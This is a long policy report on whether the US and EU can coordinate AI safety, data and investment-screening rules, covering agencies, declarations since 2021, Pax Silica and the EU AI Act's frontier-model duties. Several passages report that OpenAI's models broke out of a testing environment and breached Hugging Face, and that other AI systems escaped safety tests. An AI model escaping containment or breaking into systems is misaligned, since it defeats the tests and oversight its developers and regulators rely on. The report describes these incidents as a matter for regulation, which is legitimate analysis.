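# Can the United States and the European Union coordinate on AI safety, data and investment screening, and what does acting separately cost?

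## What is there to coordinate, and who can decide on each side?

The United States and the European Union (EU) both regulate artificial intelligence, mostly separately. The EU is a union of 27 countries with a common market and, in many fields, common law. Most developers of the leading Western AI models are based in the United States but also sell in Europe, where EU law applies to what they sell, so they work under two sets of rules. Coordination here means anything the two sides do to make those rules compatible, from a call between officials to a single common law.

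The rules fall into three areas. Safety rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. Data rules govern which personal data a company may collect, train its models on and transfer across borders. Investment rules govern who may buy into an AI company. A government can review foreign investment in domestic companies (inbound screening) and review or prohibit domestic investment in foreign ones (outbound screening).

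Export controls overlap with both safety and investment. An export control requires permission to send a technology abroad or to give foreign nationals access to it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, under the second requirement, barred foreign nationals from using two new models of the American developer Anthropic, and the company took both offline for everyone.

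### One company under both sets of rules

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, meets all three areas on both sides of the Atlantic.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a formal investigation could open in December or January and end in a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales. EU law may not cover the episode, because the AI Act exempts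 research and the models escaped during tests.

Also in October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, subpoenaed the same two companies for records on safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The European Commission was using a law written for AI, whereas the FTC is an agency that Congress created in 1914.

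The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what OpenAI's users in the EU type into ChatGPT. OpenAI needs a legal ground under the GDPR to move those conversations to servers in the United States. As an American company, it must also follow a 2025 Justice Department rule that restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and a few other countries.

OpenAI has been buying European startups. In December 2025 it agreed to acquire Neptune, a Warsaw company whose tools show developers what happens while a model trains. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) cites a reported price below $400 million in stock. Six months later OpenAI agreed to buy Ona (officially Gitpod GmbH), whose software lets AI agents keep working in the cloud after users shut down their own machines (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration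 startup Ona*, 2026). The Ona purchase was conditional on "required regulatory approvals". A European fund that wanted a large stake in OpenAI could in turn face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews inbound investment for national security risk.

A common summary, that Brussels regulates while Washington acts, needs to be tested. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* calls a similar claim a stereotype that oversimplifies.

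### Who decides in the European Union

EU institutions have only the powers that the member states gave them by treaty, and the treaty leaves national security to each member state alone. The closer a matter comes to national security, the less the Commission can promise a foreign partner.

The Commission's powers are strongest on safety. It proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, adopt them. National authorities enforce most EU laws, but under the AI Act of 2024 the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) traces these powers to Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. National governments advise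 through an AI Board and can lobby for further measures, as Hungary has by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the companies. But the Act does not cover AI that a government uses solely for defence or national security, so an agreement on military uses would need the consent of national governments.

In the EU, national data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, but only the Commission can issue adequacy decisions, which find that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The EU's Court of Justice can annul these decisions.

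Member states make the final decision on foreign investments in their own companies, though the Commission may give an opinion. France vetoed a sale of assets by the satellite operator Eutelsat even though the buyer came from inside the EU. The law firm Clifford Chance reads the case as a sign that EU buyers are not exempt when a government sees its sovereignty at stake. France tightened its checks further in August 2026, according to Euronews' *France tightens checks on foreign purchases of 'sensitive' firms* (2026). When the South Korean group Samsung led a €3 billion funding round for the French developer Mistral, which Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported in September, any decision on the foreign stakes was therefore up to the French government.

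Export controls follow a similar pattern, in which the EU has a common list of sensitive goods but national governments issue the licences. American negotiators have therefore dealt with those governments individually. To keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, the US government pressed the Netherlands, where their maker ASML is based, and later tried to win over other European countries whose firms supply the components. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) recounts this history and counts the lack of a unified EU position on China among the main barriers to cooperation. The United States has little reason to wait for such a position while it can negotiate with one government at a time.

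### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, the President directs the departments that do the daily work. Commerce writes and administers export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Treasury runs outbound screening and chairs CFIUS, though only the President can formally block a foreign purchase. Justice enforces the rule on bulk data and represents the federal government in court, including in disputes with the states.

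Congress can overrule nearly all of this by statute, and it grants most of the departments' legal powers. The states can legislate wherever Congress has not barred them from doing so. California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier models, and many states have privacy laws.

Each delegation would therefore lack authority where the other has it. A Commission official can speak for enforcement of the AI Act but cannot commit France to approving an investment. A US official can commit the federal government on investment and export controls, where the EU is weakest, but cannot bind California on safety.

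| Matter | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of frontier models | Commission, through the AI Office | Commerce (testing), FTC (consumer protection), states |
| Personal data | National authorities (enforcement), Commission (adequacy decisions) | FTC, Justice, states |
| Inbound investment | Member states, after an opinion from the Commission | CFIUS, President |
| Outbound investment | Member states, with recommendations from the Commission | Treasury |
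| Export controls | Common EU list, national licences | Commerce |

### Why an American promise can be short-lived

Much American AI policy rests on executive orders and on rules that departments issue under existing statutes. The president can issue an executive order alone, but it directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. A statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress, in practice usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The next president can therefore revoke an order quickly and alone, but repealing a statute requires Congress to pass another one.

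In 2024 the German Marshall Fund named the AI Act as the EU's flagship AI regulation and President Biden's 2023 executive order as the United States'. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025, but the AI Act is still law.

Departmental rules have fared little better. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. It split the EU's single market by placing Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states, among others, in a stricter tier than countries such as Germany. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Calcara and Meyers list other reversals that year. In April the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it had allowed them again by July. In September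 it extended its controls to companies majority-owned by a firm on its restricted list, then suspended the change after Trump met China's President Xi in October. An ally that had adapted its own controls to match in the spring would have had to revise them by autumn. Calcara and Meyers write that European leaders worry that any part of US policy could change in a deal with China.

EU law also changes, but more slowly. The AI Act's duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights was due to apply in August 2026, and Parliament and the Council had to pass an amending law to postpone it to December 2027.

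Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, but Trump keeps the veto, so any AI statute before 2029 will probably need support from both parties. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees the new Congress as a chance to discuss global AI governance, though one that would take time.

### A ladder of coordination

Coordination comes in degrees, and each step up requires the two legal systems to resemble each other more.

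Exchanging information is the least demanding form of coordination, because agencies can sign a memorandum and start talking without a new law. But both sides forbid officials to pass on companies' trade secrets freely, so sharing raw test results usually takes the company's consent or a specific legal basis. Access that depends on goodwill is also easy to lose. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing American models before release, had to secure that access again after a White House hold. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after months of delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

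Even so, Calcara and Meyers recommend coordination at this level, through regular policy dialogue, joint scenario planning and joint risk assessment. In April 2026, they thought a grand agreement was out of reach. Two months later, the EU joined Pax Silica, a non-binding US-led partnership on AI supply chains, so their view of the distance between the two sides may be slightly too pessimistic.

One step up, the two sides share technical methods: the same vocabulary, the same test procedures, the same standards. The Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior officials that first met in September 2021, produced a joint terminology for AI, which the German Marshall Fund (2024) counts among its results. No treaty is necessary. Each authority has only to write the common method into its own guidance, and each still draws its own conclusion from the result. If the AI Office and CAISI accepted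 the same test for, say, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a developer could run it once and hand the result to both. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out four ways in which AI might develop and finds only two joint efforts likely to pay off in all of them. Compatible evaluation, testing and standards is one. (The other concerns the supply of chipmaking machines.)

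Mutual recognition goes further. Each side keeps its own law but accepts the other's tests or certificates as proof of compliance, which requires a binding agreement. In the EU, the Council authorises the talks, the Commission negotiates, and the Council concludes the agreement, usually with Parliament's consent. The US President can often conclude such an agreement without the Senate, but a US agency may rely on a foreign result only if its statute allows it. Reaching that point can take years. Congress had to change the law in 2012 before the US Food and Drug Administration could rely on European inspections of drug factories, and the agency began doing so in 2017. Mutual recognition also requires each side to have a test or certificate with legal effect.

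A one-sided finding of equivalence covers a whole body of foreign law, whereas mutual recognition covers particular tests. The model is the EU's adequacy decision, in which the Commission examines another country's data protection. The Court of Justice requires that protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The rungs of the ladder are ranked by how alike the laws must be, and a higher rung is not always politically harder to reach. This one is in one respect easier than the one below it, because only one side has to act. That side can also withdraw the finding, and the Court has annulled two adequacy decisions on the United States.

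The highest level of coordination is identical rules. The two legislatures would have to pass the same text, or the two sides would have to conclude a treaty. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, and it may also need ratification by every EU member's national parliament if it touches powers the members have kept. Congress would also have to override state laws that differ. The rules could still diverge over time, because no court has the final say on their meaning in both the EU and the United States. Within the EU, one court has that authority, which keeps the meaning of a common text the same across members.

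## What have the two sides agreed since 2021, and why did it not go further?

Between 2021 and 2024, American and European officials got as far as a common vocabulary for AI and a first joint test of a model. In 2025 the Trump administration let most of the safety work with Europe lapse. The two sides have since agreed mainly on chips, minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain. Nearly everything they have signed since 2021 is a political statement that no court can enforce.

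| Date | Text or forum | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 to Apr 2024 | Trade and Technology Council | Took part | Took part |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed | Signed |
| Nov 2024 | International network of AI safety institutes | Member | Member |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed |
| Aug 2025 | Joint trade statement | Agreed | Agreed |
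| June 2026 | Pax Silica declaration | Signed (Dec 2025) | Signed |
| Sept 2026 | Call for mandatory testing of frontier models | Absent | Commission and several members signed |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety | Absent | Finland, France and the Netherlands signed, but not the Commission |
| 15 Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Apparently unsigned in early December |

### The Trade and Technology Council

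President Biden and the EU's leaders launched the Trade and Technology Council at a summit in Brussels in June 2021, after years of tariff disputes under the first Trump presidency. France tried to postpone the first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, because Australia had just cancelled a French submarine order in favour of American and British technology. The meeting went ahead, and cabinet secretaries and commissioners met six times in all. Ten working groups of officials did the work between meetings. One group handled technology standards, including AI, and others handled export controls and investment screening. The two sides negotiated transfers of personal data separately.

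The leaders wrote in the founding statement that their cooperation would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side. Officials could therefore compare their rules but not bargain over them. When the US government wanted the draft AI Act to define AI more narrowly, it sent its comments to European governments rather than through the council.

The main product on AI was a joint roadmap of December 2022, in which the two sides promised a shared terminology, cooperation on technical standards and measurement tools, and joint monitoring of AI risks. They published a list of 65 terms in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024, but nobody had to use either. They had published little from the planned collection of measurement methods or the tracker of new risks by the time the council stopped meeting.

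A January 2023 research agreement covered weather forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and farming. Each side would keep its data at home and share the models built with it, which avoided the dispute over data transfers.

In May 2023, the council's ministers also promised a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part, adopted one that October through its Hiroshima process.

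The council probably achieved the most on export controls. American and European officials had been meeting in its working group for months when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and they aligned their restrictions on technology sales to Russia within days. But both sides wanted the same restrictions and already had the legal powers to impose them, and neither was true for AI safety.

Mutual recognition was still possible in other fields, and in May 2023 the two sides extended their agreement on drug-factory inspections to veterinary medicines. But neither had an official AI test for the other to accept, because the US government had only a voluntary risk framework from its standards agency and the EU had no finished AI law until the summer of 2024.

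The council was also a poor place to settle trade disputes, since neither side had agreed to negotiate tariffs there. It was never formally abolished, but after the April 2024 meeting in Leuven, Belgium, both sides held elections, and the second Trump administration did not call another meeting.

### The safety institutes and their network

At Leuven the two sides announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. They promised to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, possible risks and technical trends. The two bodies held their first technical meeting in Washington in July 2024 and discussed subjects including how to mark AI-generated content.

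The dialogue had no legal force, and the two partners had different jobs. The American institute tested models under voluntary agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The AI Office was preparing to supervise the same companies and eventually to fine them. Under any president, a developer that volunteered its models for testing would have had an obvious reason not to want the results passed on to its European regulator.

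In parallel, a larger group of governments agreed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their safety institutes. The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Before the meeting, several of them ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to learn why results can differ between laboratories. The AI Office and CAISI would need this kind of work to be done before they could accept each other's evaluations.

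The network survived the change of government in Washington. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the name of its own institute.

The only binding text of the period is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, the EU and Britain signed in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. The convention obliges governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. It binds a country only after ratification, and the United States signed it two months before the election that returned Trump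 to office.

### The break of 2025

In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, about 60 states agreed on a statement in favour of AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain refused to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned European governments against "overly precautionary" regulation and promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, according to a Financial Times report that Unique Tokens reposted as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Vance also said the speech was about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

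The Commission was changing course too. In the same week it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, though it denied that American pressure had played any part. At the summit, von der Leyen promised €200 billion of investment in European AI. But the Commission kept the AI Act, so the dispute over regulation remained.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models, but it must now also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI is the AI Office's partner in the Leuven dialogue, so the AI Office now works with an agency that has a duty to resist the kind of rules the AI Office enforces. Engineers in the two offices can still compare tests, but any American official who proposes accepting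 a European requirement now has to explain how that fits CAISI's mission.

### What the trade statement of August 2025 promised on AI

The tariff dispute led the two sides to resume negotiations. On 21 August 2025 they published a joint statement under which the United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The statement's few clauses on AI are mostly about buying and securing hardware.

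- The EU "intends" to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres.
- It also plans to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States", to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States will then try to make chip exports to the EU easier.
- European companies are "expected" to invest another $600 billion in strategic sectors of the American economy by 2028.
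- The two sides will cooperate on reviews of inbound and outbound investment and on export controls.

The statement is not a treaty, and the Commission could not have carried out much of it alone. The Commission does not buy chips for Europe's data centres, cannot order companies to invest abroad, and must leave export licences and investment decisions to national governments. The clause on technology security is also one-sided, because it has the EU follow American requirements that the United States can change at any time.

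The clause on investment and export controls includes no common list, deadline or joint body, but it shows that the Trump administration wanted to cooperate with the EU in these fields while it was attacking European regulation. The statement does not mention the AI Act. The two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not part of the deal.

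### Pax Silica and the EU's late entry

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The *Pax Silica Declaration* describes reliable supply chains as indispensable to the signatories' economic security, and its scope runs from energy and critical minerals to chips and AI models. The December version, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, has a sentence near the top recalling President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy. A copy on the Lithuanian government's website does not have that sentence there, possibly because someone softened the text for European readers.

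Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the early members. The EU was not, and Finland and Sweden joined before it did. In May 2026 the Commission confirmed that it was in talks with the US government to "explore EU participation", according to *Pax Silica*, a hostile opinion piece (Howell, 2026).

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, at the group's second summit in Washington, even though the US Commerce Department had just cut Europeans off from Anthropic's newest models. EU officials had responded to the cutoff by promoting digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that the order "brands allies as adversaries". Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at about the same time. By Bean's count, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax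 Silica*, the group then had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

The Commission's stated reasons were a more resilient supply of chips, new business for European companies and, perhaps surprisingly, more technological autonomy for Europe.

IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists some practical promises from the summit: $50 million in American foreign assistance, a training programme with Stanford University, and Pax Pass, a platform meant to help valuable AI supply-chain goods move between members. At the summit, 35 countries also signed a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which favours growth over restrictions on AI and takes the word "opportunity" from Vance's remarks in Paris.

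The US government also drafted a one-page AI partnership in June. A single page leaves little room for the difficult parts, such as who may see a company's test results and what happens when the two sides disagree about them. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to work out what a technology dialogue should cover, how often it should meet and at what level. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the likely subjects were frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Axios that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU had set the same limit for the Trade and Technology Council in 2021.

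### The French objection and the American reply

France was the loudest critic of the EU joining Pax Silica. French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe" and said it contradicted the EU's policy of reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers, including American ones. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports these objections, citing Euronews. Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in quarrels between Western allies, but the French objection is well documented elsewhere.

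The American reply comes mainly from Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica. Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He argues that no country makes everything AI requires, so if each ally tries to build the whole supply chain itself, all of them will spend more and get worse technology. He also argues that the real dependence is on opponents who use supply chains for political coercion, a point that Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* sets out at length.

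Helberg is right that the EU cannot reduce its dependence on American chips by staying out of a non-binding group. It would still depend on the same suppliers and would meet with them less often. The danger from China is also real, because Chinese companies process most of the world's rare earths, which chip and machine makers need.

But in the same Hudson speech, Helberg said that one of three fronts in the AI race was making sure that "American-led systems are the global default", which is roughly what the French critics accuse the United States of wanting. The June order gave these critics a second argument, because it showed that the US government would cut off allies at short notice. Pax Silica addresses dependence on China but not on the United States.

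It is less clear how much the EU gave up by joining. The Commission stressed that the declaration is not legally binding. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. CEPA's *Pax Silica*, from an American think tank that favours close ties with Europe, criticises its unclear membership criteria and vague commitments. Such a text would be hard to use to control any member. Bean makes similar criticisms but still thinks the group is the best placed of its kind.

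However, the US government may want more from members than the text requires. In a draft letter that Reuters saw in August, the State Department wrote that a country could not belong to both the American-led coalition on AI and a rival Chinese one (Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* (2026) discusses the letter). If the department enforced that condition, membership would limit a country's foreign policy, even though no treaty had done so.

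### Calls for mandatory testing, without the United States

European leaders returned to the subject of AI safety in September 2026. On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries (the Canadian Press counted 20) and the European Commission. The signatories included Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. They cited AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and broken into real computer systems.

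Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, summarises what they asked for:

- Companies should test a model before release and let qualified outside experts assess it, and the testing should be mandatory.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

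The last request, for a body that verifies compliance, goes well beyond anything in the Trade and Technology Council. Such a body would need access to companies and probably a treaty. But the statement created no duties, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. At the UN that week, the US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI, The Canadian Press reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

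Without the United States, the signatories have no authority over the leading American developers at home. The EU already sets conditions on its own for companies that sell in its market. The call is only a request so far, but it could extend the same conditions to more markets if the signatories pass laws to match it.

France had its own text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies signed on 9 November. Neither the United States nor the Commission signed, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. The developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including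 during training and internal use.

The declaration assigns a role to the renamed network of institutes, to which CAISI and the AI Office both belong. American companies could therefore follow a common evaluation method that their own government has not endorsed. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that Google and Meta did not sign either, and that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced. The declaration's value will depend on whether the first standardised results appear.

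### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days later, on 15 November, the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Australia and Singapore had also signed the September call for mandatory testing, and Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Declaration. Those four governments evidently see no contradiction between joining an American supply-chain pact and asking for safety rules that the Trump administration dislikes.

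The new declaration turns Pax Silica into something closer to an economic security pact. According to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that draws on the Financial Times and Euronews, the signatories link economic security directly to national security and agree to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions. "Sensitive technologies" cover software, materials and know-how, plus the parts, raw materials and equipment used to make them. "Critical infrastructure" extends to ports, transport, communications, energy and digital platforms. The signatories plan five working groups, including one on policy frameworks that promote innovation and another on technology security.

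Helberg told the Financial Times that a chip's design, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries, and that the signatories now treat protecting them as a shared responsibility. But the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding restrictions on exports to China. The EU and the United States promised in August 2025 to cooperate on export controls, so they still have no common list for that cooperation.

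European governments objected before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists their objections as vague definitions, a disagreement over the word "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's freedom to regulate.

The complaint about definitions is the most practical one. The wording is so broad that almost any industrial good could count as sensitive technology, and some EU members asked for objective criteria. They feared that without such criteria the US government would decide case by case what the terms cover, then press its allies to restrict trade. The AI diffusion rule had given them a recent reason to worry.

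The dispute over "superintelligence" was partly legal. The Trump administration wanted the text to use the term "super intelligence". The AI Act regulates "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", and adding a term with no legal definition could have caused confusion about what the EU had agreed to. The Commission asked for a note saying that it understands the term to mean artificial intelligence, and the final text has a footnote to that effect for "some participants". The US negotiators therefore gave way on a small point of European law.

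The two sides were further apart on regulation. The US government has long criticised the AI Act and sees Pax Silica as a way to promote lighter rules. European officials could expect the US to raise the Act in the working group on innovation, even though the Commission says its legislation is not negotiable.

The EU missed the ceremony because the Commission still had no mandate to sign by 15 November, although member states had authorised it to negotiate on the 11th. It needed a mandate even though the text is non-binding, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission needs the Council's approval even for a non-binding agreement with another country. US officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within the week.

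They had apparently not done so by early December. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese official paper that calls the signatories an exclusive circle, still listed the United States and nine participants. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also counted ten. Neither is an authority on European diplomacy, so both could have missed a quiet signature in late November. A longer delay would have a precedent, since the EU joined Pax Silica itself six months after its launch.

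### The push for global rules after the midterms

After the Democrats won in November, the Commission had new hope for an agreement on safety. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that voters' concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the result, and that EU officials think a weaker Trump and a public backlash against technology companies make a global pact more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing such a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again.

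The United States could limit what each of these forums achieves. It takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, which gives it much of the control over the agenda. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, looks more promising in this respect because Britain holds its presidency next. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. But the G20 works by consensus, so the Trump administration could block an agreement there too. The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution without American consent, but it cannot bind the United States, which has a veto in the Security Council.

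Canada has instead proposed a new international Technology Stability Board for AI. Carney raised the idea with other leaders in September 2026, and the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed it with G7 counterparts, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to back the plan in an open letter to its leaders. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that the board was urgently needed (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

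The new board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. In that board, finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards to put into their own law. The board reviews whether they have done so but cannot force them to. If the new board worked the same way, the United States could join without a treaty or a Senate vote, and the EU could join without reopening the AI Act. It would be much weaker than the verifying body that the September signatories had in mind, and probably easier to set up for that reason.

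The G20 created the Financial Stability Board within months in 2009, but it was responding to a financial crisis and could build on an older forum of regulators. The nearest equivalent to that forum for AI is the network of evaluation institutes, where American and European officials already meet.

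## What does the EU require of frontier model developers?

The EU's AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, unlike the declarations that American and European officials have signed since 2021. Every developer covered by the Act must document its model and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

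### How a model enters and leaves the top category

The Act sorts models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, or a systemic-risk model for short.

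A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the upper threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the safety institutes tested together in 2024, took nearly four times as much compute as the threshold.

Developers can count compute before anyone tests the finished model, which makes it a convenient trigger for the rules. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers get the same abilities with less compute. The Act therefore lets the Commission apply the rules to a model below the threshold or exempt one above it.

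A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, according to the European Commission's summary of the procedure in *Article 52*. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can put the model in the category itself. It can also designate a model trained with less compute. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, test results and the number of business users in the EU.

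A developer can seek release from the extra duties by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, its developer can request a new assessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

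### The duties themselves

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on their models the information they need. They must also publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. The policy must respect authors and publishers who have opted out of data mining of their work, as EU law has allowed since 2019. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model is a systemic-risk model, but they must still adopt the policy and publish the summary.

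Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties, which Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists:

- They must evaluate the model, which includes having testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples: AI escaping human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
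- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, within deadlines that depend on the harm.
- They must secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and developers who follow it put most of the work into two documents.

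A company writes one Safety and Security Framework for all its systemic-risk models. In it, the company describes the dangers it tests for, the level of capability at which each would become unacceptable, the safeguards it would add before a model reached that level, and who is responsible. For each model it then writes a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office before release.

For hacking, a company might set its limit at a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. In the Model Report, it would have to give its test results, estimate how close the model came to the limit, describe the safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The AI Office can object that the limit is too lax, but because the company chooses it, there is no official limit to hold the company to.

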